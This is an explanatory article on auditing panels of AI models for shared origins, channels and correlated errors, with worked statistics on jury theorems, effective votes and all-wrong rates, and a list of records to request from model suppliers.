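# Auditing panels of AI models for shared origins in policy, medical and financial advice

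## Panels of AI models and the ways their members can depend on one another

A panel of AI models is a group of models, called members, that all receive the same question. A person or a program then compares or combines their answers. Researchers and sellers also call a panel a council, a consortium or an ensemble. People use panels for the same reason they seek a second medical opinion. A conclusion looks safer when sources that have had no contact with one another all reach it.

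An official might ask five models from five companies whether a draft import rule conflicts with a trade treaty, and all five might say it does not. How much the other four answers add to the first depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong on one such question in ten. If their errors are independent, all five will be wrong together once in 100,000 questions. If they always err on the same questions, all five will be wrong together once in ten questions, and the other four answers add nothing. Real panels fall between these extremes, and the companies' names are a poor guide to where a given panel falls. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families and found that together they carried about as much information as two independent voters.

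### How developers make a language model, and how people use it

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A model may have billions of them. To build a model from scratch, a developer starts with random weights and runs pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The developer then trains the model further on example answers and on people's ratings of the model's own answers. *An empirical study of LoRA-based fine-tuning of large language models* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with about 8 billion weights, was pretrained on roughly 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers now put a growing share of their effort into the later stages, known as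 post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article about the international scientific assessment of that name.

Pretraining is expensive, so many developers build on existing models. They can take the finished weights of another developer's model (the parent) and train it further. They can also use distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The Chinese company DeepSeek did both. It took six existing models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, and trained them all on the same 800,000 examples from its own larger models (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The resulting models have names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which identify both parent and teacher, but few model names are this informative.

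A hosting service keeps a model's weights on its servers, and routing software may choose which service or model handles a request. Whoever runs the application adds a prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's question. Many applications also let the model search the web or a store of documents, and add the results to its input along with the question. A false statement in an answer can therefore come from the weights, if the model learned it in training, or from a page the model has just read. Anything that members share while in use is a channel: a search index, a document store, a hosting service, a router, a prompt, or access to one another's answers.

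### Panels on general sale

OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one interface, released a ready-made panel on June 13, 2026. The default members listed on its *Fusion* page are the latest versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, OpenAI's GPT Sol and Google's Gemini Pro. A cheaper preset uses Gemini Flash with two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi. Most of these entries point to the newest version of a model, so the panel's members can change while its name stays the same.

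The members answer in parallel, and each has the same web search and page-fetching tools. An analyst model then sorts their replies into agreements, contradictions, gaps and points that only one member raised, and the model that called the panel writes the final answer. The guide to OpenRouter's *Fusion Router* describes what all or most members agree on as "higher-confidence consensus" but gives no error rate. According to the guide, the calling model decides whether to use the panel, unless the programmer forces the call. An official who believes that three models answered the treaty question may therefore have the answer of only one. The raw response contains an entry for the panel only when the panel ran, but an official who reads just the final message can't tell whether it did.

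Microsoft's blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* by gauravanand (2026) describes two multi-model features that the company added on March 30, 2026 to Researcher, the report-writing tool in its Copilot assistant. In one of them, Council, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a complete report on the same question, and a judge model summarises where the reports agree and diverge. Microsoft's help page says users can then choose an output "with higher confidence". Users need to belong to an early-access program to use Council.

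Critique, the other feature, has one model draft a report and a second model review it. The reviewer sees the draft, so its approval is weaker evidence than a separate answer to the question would be. Review seems to help. On a benchmark of 100 research tasks, Critique scored 2.58 points higher on factual accuracy than Researcher with a single model. But the grader was GPT-5.2, made by OpenAI, one of the companies whose models do the drafting and reviewing. The result also doesn't show whether the reviewer, answering alone, would have avoided the drafter's mistakes.

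### The worry about monoculture

Doubts about such agreement grew out of an older argument about monoculture, the farming term for growing a single crop, which a single disease can wipe out. Computer-security researchers borrowed the word for networks whose machines all run the same software, and by 2009 Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider were trying to put that risk into context. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, applied the argument to decisions. In their model, employers rank job applicants either with a common algorithm or with their own judgement. If every employer uses the algorithm, the overall quality of hiring can fall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than any one employer. An employer who chooses second from a shared ranking is subject to the same mistakes as the first, whereas one using separate judgement would assess the remaining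 applicants afresh.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) looked at the same situation from the applicant's side. If several employers' systems share training data or an underlying model, they may all reject the same person, an effect the paper calls outcome homogenization. Its experiments supported this concern when systems shared training data.

A later theoretical paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), derived a tight bound on the loss of welfare in one kind of hiring market. It concluded that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare, but left the question open for other models of monoculture. This result offers little reassurance to the official with the treaty question. A market can absorb many shared mistakes and still place most people well, but a panel's user treats agreement as evidence about one particular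 answer, and a shared mistake makes that agreement misleading.

The Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, in *Scaling Sameness* (2026), applied the argument to groups of AI agents under the name "monoculture collapse". It warns that such a collapse looks like success, since every member confirms every other, and advises organisations to treat unanimous agreement on ambiguous or novel questions as a possible warning sign. The restriction to those questions matters because correct answers converge naturally, as Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, since a task usually has a single solution. Five good models will agree on the capital of France whether or not they have anything in common. An auditor therefore cannot tell a sound panel from a collapsed one by agreement alone, and has to ask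 what the members share.

### Four claims behind the word "independent"

A seller who calls the members of a panel independent may be making any of four claims, and each calls for its own evidence.

| Claim | How it could fail for the official's five models | What tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate starting weights | Two of the companies built on the same parent model | Audit of origins |
| Separate texts and teachers | Several models learned treaty law from one mistaken commentary, or from one teacher model | Audit of origins |
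| Separate channels | One search index supplied all five with an outdated copy of the treaty | Audit of channels |
| Separate errors | The models go wrong on the same questions, for whatever reason | Audit of errors |

Two models can start from separate weights and still learn from the same teacher. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) count two models as independent if their training began from separate random weights, even if both learned from the same data or one is a distillation of the other. By that definition, DeepSeek's student built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is independent of its student built on Llama-3.1-8B, as long as the Qwen and Llama parents began separately. Yet both students were trained on the same 800,000 examples, including any mistakes in them. The definition suits a test of whether one developer reused another's weights, which is what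 Zhu and colleagues study, but it would mislead an official who took a certificate of independence in this sense as a promise of separate opinions.

Models from different companies can share starting weights. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B. A parent model passes on what it learned from its training texts, so two models with a common parent have learned partly from the same texts. Later training can add a great deal. Llemma, another descendant of Llama 2, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number Meta used to train Llama 2.

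Panel members can share a channel without sharing an origin, and vice versa. Two members with no parent, teacher or training text in common might use the same search tool. If the top result for the treaty question is a page with a repealed clause, both may repeat it. Two copies of a single model might instead run on different hosting companies' servers, with different prompts and search indexes. They share no channel, but a falsehood that the model picked up in pretraining will still turn up in both.

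Two models from different companies can make more similar errors than two models from the same company. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same 300 claims, each with the same packet of evidence, and asked them to classify each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough information. They compared the models by error consistency, which is 0 when two models are right and wrong together as often as their accuracy alone predicts, and 1 when their errors fall on exactly the same claims. Two sizes of Qwen, with 9 and 27 billion weights, scored 0.52. The larger Qwen and Gemma 4 31B, a model from Google, a rival company, scored 0.78. Both of these models were wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

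One of the claims suggests why. It was that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence reported the attack and the sentences but not the names. The small Qwen accepted the claim, in line with the professional fact-checkers, while the large Qwen and Gemma both answered that there was not enough information. The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, and the two larger models took it literally. So part of the resemblance may come from how capable models read one shared prompt, which Pavlíček and colleagues had developed with the small Qwen. The results refute the rule of thumb that models from different companies make different mistakes, but a single prompt and a single run cannot establish that such models generally err alike.

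Two members that draw on the same document store may still show unrelated errors on a test of 100 questions, because the documents behind those questions were correct. When someone files a wrong document, both fail at once. An audit of errors only covers the questions and conditions it tested, so it cannot replace checking which channels the members share.

### Correlation, null hypotheses and p-values

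Correlation, the first of three statistical ideas that recur in all of these tests, measures how strongly two things go together. Suppose two members answer the same 100 questions and each gets 20 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 4 questions, since 20% of 20 is 4. If they are both wrong on 12, the error correlation is 0.5, and if they are both wrong on all 20, it is 1. (The correlation is the excess of joint errors over chance, 0.12 − 0.04, divided by 0.2 × 0.8, the largest excess possible at these error rates.) A value of 0 means no linear association. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found an average of 0.43 between models from six laboratories on 41 questions. The correlation was positive under both of the paper's grading methods, but its size differed between them, which is a reason to be cautious about any single figure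 of this kind.

Error consistency is calculated similarly, but from the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. The share expected from their accuracies alone is subtracted from this, and the difference is divided by its largest possible value. In the example with 12 joint errors, the models are both right or both wrong on 84 questions, compared with 68 expected by chance. The difference of 16, divided by its maximum of 32, is again 0.5. The two measures are equal when both models have the same error rate, but differ when one model is much better than the other.

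A null hypothesis is the assumption that a test tries to refute, usually that nothing of interest is going on. Zhu and colleagues test the null hypothesis that two sets of weights are independent of each other. Kuai and colleagues test the null hypothesis that two models' errors are unrelated after accounting for how hard each question is. Refuting one does not refute the other, so proof that two models share a parent does not show that they fail together on treaty questions, nor does a pattern of joint failures prove that they share a parent.

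A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Kuai and colleagues find it by simulation. They estimate how likely each model is to fail at each level of difficulty, simulate results for the two models independently at those rates, and calculate how much the simulated failures overlap. They repeat this many times. If only about 1 in 100 simulated pairs overlaps at least as much as the real pair, the p-value is about 0.01, and the real overlap is hard to explain by coincidence.

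Auditors misread p-values in predictable ways. They take a p-value of 0.01 to mean a 1% chance that the models are independent, or a large p-value to prove independence, although a test with 41 questions can easily miss a moderate correlation. They also overlook the false alarms that many comparisons produce. Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models, which makes 210 pairs. If all the models had been unrelated, a threshold of 0.05 would still have flagged about ten pairs. A panel of five has only ten pairs, but an auditor who tests each pair in several ways needs a correction for multiple testing, such as the one Kuai and colleagues apply.

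### The order of an audit

The audit begins with the decision that the panel supports. Before testing anything, the auditor sets a limit on how often a unanimous panel may be wrong, which determines how many test questions the audit needs and how much error correlation the user can tolerate. The auditor then asks the suppliers for records of which models and versions answered, which parent and teacher models they came from, and which hosts and search services they used. The suppliers' replies also determine which tests are possible. Comparing weights requires access to the weights, while testing errors requires only black-box access (the ability to put questions to the models and read their replies) and a set of verified answers.

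Once the auditor has the records, they test whether any two members descend from the same parent model, and then whether they learned from the same teacher or the same texts. The auditor does this before measuring errors because knowing about a common origin helps them decide where to look for common mistakes, and gives them reason to suspect such mistakes on questions that no test will include. Next, the auditor measures whether the members fail alike more often than the difficulty of the questions explains. The auditor then checks for shared channels, ideally with the panel running exactly as its users run it.

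The last step is to adapt the audit to the field, because hospitals, governments and financial firms differ in how much harm a shared mistake does and how soon anyone discovers it. For the official with the import rule, a verified answer may not exist until a trade tribunal rules, perhaps years later. The audit would therefore have to measure errors on older disputes that tribunals have already settled, and those rulings may well be in the models' training data.

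## Setting the standard: what agreement is worth when members err together

An auditor who sees a panel's results before choosing a pass mark will be tempted to choose one that the panel meets. Suppose the official with the import rule wants to act without further checks whenever all five models agree, and can accept being wrong in at most 1% of those cases. Whether a panel meets that pass mark depends on how often its members err and how often they err together, but the classic theorem in favour of panels accounts for only the first.

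### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If the voters are independent and each has the same probability, greater than one half, of choosing correctly, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. For example, if each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists two conditions that are easy to overlook: there are exactly two alternatives, and every voter picks exactly one. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a panel in which a model answers "it depends", even if the models are independent.

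Three voters, each right with probability p, produce a correct majority if all three are right, which has probability p × p × p, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3 × p × p × (1 − p). The total is 3p² − 2p³. Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if the voters are independent, meaning that whether one is right has no bearing on whether another is. If the three are always right or wrong together, the majority is right with probability p, the same as a single voter.

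*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes a panel close to that extreme. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made trading calls on the same shares on the same days, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96. The panel's majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as one such model would be, whereas a majority of independent voters with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a matching formula for unanimous answers. If k independent members each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, a unanimous answer is right with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). Five such members, each right 90% of the time, would be wrong in about one unanimous answer in 59,000, so they would very easily meet the official's pass mark of 1%. Correlated errors can make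 wrong unanimous answers far more common.

Under the same model, those five excellent, independent members would disagree on about 41% of questions, so disagreement alone is no reason to mark a panel down. A narrow majority is less likely to be right, though. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, Sasahara and colleagues calculate that the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

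Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the theorem's premises of independence and competence are in tension. In the treaty example, the five models' errors seem closest to independent when we hold fixed the question and everything that makes it hard. But if most commentaries misread the clause, each model may have much less than an even chance of getting that question right, and then adding models makes the majority less likely to be right.

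*Odds Law* (2026) shows that, in very large panels, the share of questions the majority gets wrong equals the share on which some common cause pushes the members' accuracy below one half. If no common cause does so, the majority still converges on the right answer as members are added, and correlation only slows it down. An auditor therefore needs to know whether there are questions that most of the panel gets wrong together, as well as how strongly errors correlate on average.

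### The effective number of votes

The most common way to summarize dependence among a panel's members is to convert the panel into an equivalent number of independent voters. Clemen and Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. The formula now used for panels comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling.

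It rests on how much the share of correct votes varies from question to question. If each vote has variance v, the share of correct votes among k independent voters has variance v/k. An average error correlation of r multiplies that by 1 + (k − 1)r. A group of n independent voters would have variance v/n, and setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A panel of nine members with an average error correlation of 0.391 is worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more members with the same average correlation cannot raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Five members are worth about 2 votes, and the next four add only about 0.2.

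These figures come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, by Guneet Kohli of Apple. The nine members included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. In the main test, each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item, and counted the most common human label as correct. In the third dataset, AlphaNLI, the models instead chose between two candidate explanations. In a fourth test, RewardBench, they judged which of two replies to a prompt was better.

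| Test | Panel's majority vote | Best single member | Prediction for independent members | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The best single member roughly matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three tests. The comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because nobody can identify the best member without an answer key. On MNLI the average member scored 67.5%, so using the panel would have been better than picking a member at random. But a user who has an answer key, as an auditor must, should check whether the panel is worth running.

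Unanimity also proved much weaker evidence than the theorem implies. On MNLI, the nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%, compared with the 99.99% predicted for independent voters. Their error rate when unanimous was therefore 9.1%, about nine times the official's standard of 1%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. They gave the same wrong label on 29 of these and different wrong labels on the other 22, where a user would at least have seen a split.

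Some of these errors are debatable. Kohli deliberately drew a third of the items from those people disagreed on most, and 36 of the 51 items that every model missed came from that third. On average, 35% of the human annotators had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. But ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli's prediction for independent members also allows for difficulty, in three broad bands, but separating shared difficulty from shared origin takes a more careful test.

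Kohli estimates that human panels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same three datasets, about twice as many as the models. These panels are simulated, as Kohli explains in a footnote. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels from the pool of 100, treating the annotators as interchangeable, and did not follow a fixed group of ten people from item to item. The answer key came from the same pool. The comparison suggests that people's errors are more varied than models', but it doesn't establish what a real committee of ten would be worth, particularly if its members had trained together.

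More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each member's error habits from the pattern of votes alone, and a scheme that gives more accurate members more weight. Across all four tests, neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's actual performance and the performance predicted if its members erred independently, even though the second used the correct answers to set its weights. A third method, which penalises members whose errors correlate, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. Removing a member often worked better than reweighting. On MNLI, dropping one model raised accuracy in six of the nine cases, and dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points.

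The result held when Kohli reworded the prompt or reversed the order of the labels. But asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and cut the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. An auditor should therefore test a panel with the prompt its users run.

### Why two or three votes can still be enough

A panel with few effective votes can still be accurate. In Kohli's results, the panel was most accurate on RewardBench, the test with the fewest effective votes. The formula describes how steady the vote share is, and a panel can be accurate whether or not that share is steady, as long as its members are nearly always right.

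A larger panel at Amazon provides stronger evidence. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) combined seven models with three prompts each to make 21 judges. They checked whether 12,726 product descriptions in four languages supported a stated attribute, such as "colour: silver". The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The majority was still right 95.0% of the time, and no single judge did better. An expert reviewed 100 unanimous verdicts and found none that needed changing, and a second reviewer who could not see the first one's labels agreed.

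These results should be discounted somewhat. An expert settled the answer only in the 11.1% of cases where the panel's majority contradicted the label that came with the product. In all other cases the panel's vote counted as correct, which favours the panel in any comparison with its members. Both reviewers were researchers on the project. Even with no errors in 100 verdicts, the true error rate could be up to 3% at 95% confidence, so even this panel has not shown that it meets the official's standard.

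Even so, two panels that were each worth between two and three votes had very different error rates when their members all agreed. Kohli's panel was wrong on 29 of 319 unanimous answers, and Amazon's was wrong on none of 100. The tasks probably explain much of the gap. You can usually tell from a product title whether a laptop stand is silver, whereas Kohli deliberately chose sentences that human readers disagree about. An official should ask which of these tasks the treaty question resembles more.

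The Amazon panel was also more accurate when its judges came from different model families than when they only had different prompts. Three judges from three families, with one prompt each, were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for three judges from one family with three different prompts. Rewording a question for the same model adds little beyond extra votes.

Kohli recommends caution when a panel has fewer effective votes than half its members. Used as a pass mark, this rule is stricter for larger panels, because a panel of k members fails when its average correlation exceeds 1/(k − 1). The limit is 0.25 for a panel of five and 0.125 for a panel of nine. A panel of two can never fail, even if its members make every mistake together. The Amazon panel, with 2.6 effective votes from 21 members, fails by a wide margin. The effective number of votes is useful for deciding whether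 another member is worth adding, but a pass mark has to be based on the mistakes themselves.

### How often two members accept the same false claim

With two members, the link between correlation and mistakes is exact. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define false agreement as two models accepting the same false claim. If the first accepts a share p1 of all false claims, the second accepts a share p2, and their errors have correlation r, then the rate of false agreement is

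p1p2 + r√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. If two members have error rates of 10% and 5% and err independently, they will both accept 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 adds about 2 percentage points, for a total of about 2.5%. The total cannot exceed 5%, the stronger member's own error rate, and it reaches that maximum at a correlation of only 0.69. At that point the weaker member catches none of the stronger one's mistakes, but an auditor who assumes that the worst possible correlation is 1 might find 0.69 tolerable.

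These are percentages of the false claims, but the official sees the claims that both members accepted. Suppose that half of 1,000 claims are false, the false-agreement rate is 2.5%, and both members accept 90% of the true claims. They accept about 12 false claims and 450 true ones, so fewer than 3% of the accepted claims are false. If 900 of the 1,000 are false, they accept about 22 false claims and 90 true ones, so one accepted claim in five is false. The same two models can therefore pass in one office and fail in another, because the share of false claims depends on what each office asks about.

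The formula also explains why buying models from different companies may reduce false agreement less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers that judged each claim from a model's internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and the members' error rates account for the rest. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. All these calculations require an answer key; without one, an auditor can only put limits on false agreement.

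### Questions that every member gets wrong

With three or more members, correlations between pairs are no longer enough to show how often all the members err together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) starts from the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every member gets wrong. If a panel's output is always one of its members' answers, as with a vote or a router, its accuracy cannot exceed 100% minus the all-wrong rate, because on those questions there is no right answer to choose. This ceiling doesn't strictly apply to a product such as OpenRouter's Fusion, in which a model writes a new final answer and could in principle correct all the members.

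Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine the all-wrong rate. In an invented example that shows why, two panels, each with three members, answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions.

| Number of members who are wrong | Panel A: questions | Panel B: questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 56 |
| One | 12 | 36 |
| Two | 24 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 8 |

In both panels, each member is wrong on 20 questions and each pair is wrong together on 8. Every pairwise correlation is therefore 0.25, and each panel is worth two effective votes. Each panel is also unanimous on 64 questions, but Panel A's unanimous answers are all correct, while 8 of Panel B's, or one in eight, are wrong. No statistic computed only from pairs of members can distinguish the two panels.

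Panel A is nevertheless the worse choice for anyone who follows the majority. Its majority is wrong on 24 questions, more than any single member gets wrong, while Panel B's is wrong on 8. Which panel is better depends on whether the user acts on unanimous answers or on majority votes, so the auditor has to settle that before setting the pass mark.

Pairwise correlation does limit how often a large panel's majority can fail. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) works out a case in which each answer is wrong 5.5% of the time and the correlation is 0.12. If the correlation comes entirely from questions that every member gets wrong, the majority of a very large panel fails on 0.7% of questions. Other error patterns with the same correlation could raise that rate, but not above 3.1%. Such limits are too loose to use at correlations like those in Kohli's panel. With an error rate of 10% and a correlation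 of 0.39, the same inequality allows the majority to fail on up to 18% of questions, which is more often than a single member fails.

### Predicting joint failure, and counting it

Calculating an all-wrong rate from pairwise correlations requires an assumption about how errors cluster. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) uses a bell-curve model called a Gaussian copula, in which each member has a hidden score on each question and errs if that score falls below a threshold set by its overall error rate. In the simplest version, the score is √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × e, where U is a random quantity shared by all members, such as how easy the question is; e is a random quantity specific to each member; and ρ is the correlation between any two members' scores.

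Under this statistical model, adding members cannot bring the error rate to zero. If each member has accuracy a, the best way of combining an unlimited number of them still has an error rate of Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√ρ), where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. If every member is right 90% of the time and ρ is 0.55, the lowest possible error rate is about 4%. The average ρ was 0.55 among the 12 AI models that Turkmen and colleagues tested on 8,366 true-or-false medical questions. They fitted the statistical model to each pair of members and simulated how many members would fail at once, and the simulated pattern closely resembled the real one. Combining members reduced the error rate only slightly, from about 17% for the best one alone to 16.3% for their best selection of five.

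Chen argues that the Gaussian model underestimates how often every model fails at once. In Chen's data, 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. The simple Gaussian model predicted 2.1%, and a version with a separate correlation for every pair of models predicted 2.3%. A different clustering assumption, which allows more joint failure, predicted 2.6%. Chen concludes that every model gets a few questions wrong together, and that no pairwise figure captures this.

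These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 17 events. The 95% confidence interval for the all-wrong rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, and the 90% interval for the ratio of the real rate to the simple prediction runs from 1.7 to 3.4. But joint failures also exceeded the prediction on a harder set of mathematics problems (13 of 298) and on programming problems given to 18 models (5 of 63).

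The two papers conflict less than they seem to. When Chen drew smaller groups at random from the 67 models, the gap between predicted and observed results disappeared for pairs and grew steadily with group size. Turkmen and colleagues had only 12 models, used true-or-false questions, which are easier to guess, and judged the fit by the overall pattern, in which rare events barely show. For a panel of five, the Gaussian model may be a reasonable way to plan an audit, for instance to estimate how many questions it needs. It shouldn't replace counting the joint failures, because it underestimates them.

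Auditors who use the model need to enter the correlation between members' hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation between whether their answers are right or wrong (0.78 against 0.53 in Chen's data). An earlier version of Chen's analysis used the lower figure and predicted an all-wrong rate of 0.16%, which made the real rate appear to be 32 times the prediction.

How often models all fail together also depends on the form of the questions. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all 52 models got wrong. When 18 models answered 79 of the same questions without seeing the options, all were wrong on 10, or 12.7%. Part of the difference may arise because 18 models are more likely than 52 to all fail together. Grading also affects the result. Five AI judges graded the open answers, and the all-wrong rate ranged from 3.8% to 24.1% depending on how many judges had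 to accept an answer. Still, multiple choice gives every model a chance to guess right, and the official's five models will have no options. An audit that tests them with multiple-choice questions could miss much of the joint failure.

### The figures an audit should report

The official's decision depends on the share of unanimous answers that are wrong, measured on questions like the real ones and reported with its upper confidence limit. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of unanimous answers are wrong, the auditor needs 299 unanimous answers with no errors, or 473 with one error. Kohli's panel agreed on about a third of MNLI questions. At that rate, the auditor would need more than 900 graded questions to get 299 unanimous answers, and trade tribunals may not have settled that many comparable disputes. With 59 unanimous answers and no errors, the auditor can show only that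 at most 5% are wrong, at the same confidence level, and the official has to decide whether that is good enough.

That figure can make a panel that rarely agrees look better than it is, so the report should also state how often the panel was unanimous. It should give the error rates of the majority vote and of each member, because a panel like Panel A can be perfect when unanimous and still be worse than one of its members the rest of the time. It should also list the all-wrong rate beside the best member's error rate, because the difference between them is the most that any vote or router could gain over using that member alone. In Chen's mathematics test, that difference was 11.2 percentage points. Actual gains are usually far smaller. On a separate mix of questions, the best of four routers that Chen tried achieved 9% of the possible gain, which could be due to chance.

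Joint error rates for each pair of members show which member to replace, and the effective number of votes shows whether adding another member is likely to help. Both should come with the raw counts, so that readers can recalculate them and see how few events they are based on.

Finally, the auditor should read every question that all the members got wrong. Some of these apparent errors may come from the answer key or the grading. Chen found that an early version of the grading software had understated one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. The remaining errors are the best clues to a common cause. If the models miss several of the official's test questions by misreading the same clause, the auditor knows which commentaries to look for in their training texts and which pages in their search results.

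## Getting the records: what suppliers disclose and what access an auditor needs

A model's own account of its training is unreliable, so the auditor needs the developers' records to find out whether the official's five models learned from the same commentary. The auditor writes to each developer, and to the panel's seller if that is another company. The letter should name every model in the panel, because overlap involves two models and neither developer can see the other's records.

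### What to ask each supplier

| Ask for | What the answer would reveal |
|---|---|
| Parent models, back to the first one that began from random weights | Whether two members inherited the same weights, along with whatever the parent had learned wrongly |
| Teacher models, and the source of any other synthetic (machine-written) training data | Whether one member learned from another, or both learned from a third model |
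| The largest text sources, and every specialist source in the user's field | Whether the members learned the subject from the same reference works |
| Licensed collections | Whether two developers bought the same archive, such as a legal publisher's |
| The contractors who supplied human raters, and the raters' instructions | Whether the same people taught both models to prefer the same kind of answer |
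| Cut-off dates of the training texts | Which recent changes all the members will miss |
| Version history and exact version names | Whether the models under test are the ones that the official will use |

Much of the wording can come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of what AI developers disclose. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Several of these concern the five largest sources, by volume, of each kind of training data (public, licensed, newly written by people, or synthetic). An auditor of a panel also needs to know about smaller sources, because a commentary on a trade treaty may be the only text that explains a disputed clause, even though it is tiny compared with a web crawl.

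Auditors can easily overlook the question of who rated the models' answers during training. Developers buy rating work from outside companies such as Turing and Mercor, so two rival developers may have hired the same one. If that company's instructions to raters favored firm answers over "it depends", both models may give a firm answer where a treaty is ambiguous.

Cut-off dates help an auditor predict shared errors and choose test questions. If the parties amended the treaty in May and every member's training texts end in March, all five will apply the old clause unless a search turns up the amendment. The auditor can base test questions on a tribunal's ruling issued after the latest cut-off, since no member can have learned it from its training texts.

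Suppliers should say whether a blank answer means "none", "we don't know" or "we won't tell you". A company that built on someone else's model may not know which other models were used to train it, so the auditor has to ask the original developer. Wan and colleagues give a developer credit for admitting that it lacks information if it names the company that has it, and an auditor can ask suppliers to do the same. When a supplier refuses to answer, the auditor should report that independence is unproven. A refusal is weak evidence of overlap, because most developers refuse most such questions.

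Asking suppliers for more information is still worthwhile. After Wan and colleagues sent companies their draft scores, each company, on average, clarified or corrected its answers on 19 indicators and raised its score by nearly 10 points.

### What developers have published

The average score in the 2025 index was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which had 55 new indicators and stricter versions of several others. The scores on training data were among the lowest.

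| Developer | How it acquired its data | Size, make-up and availability of the data | Discloses parent and teacher models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | Yes |
| Google | 33% | 0% | No |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | No |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | Yes |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | Yes |
| IBM | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| All 13 companies | 31% on average | 15% on average | 7 of 13 |

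The first three rows list the developers of the default members of OpenRouter's Fusion panel. Only one of the three disclosed which models its own model was derived from, and none gave the size or make-up of its training data. The scores are for models that were current in May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, so an auditor should look for newer documents before relying on these scores.

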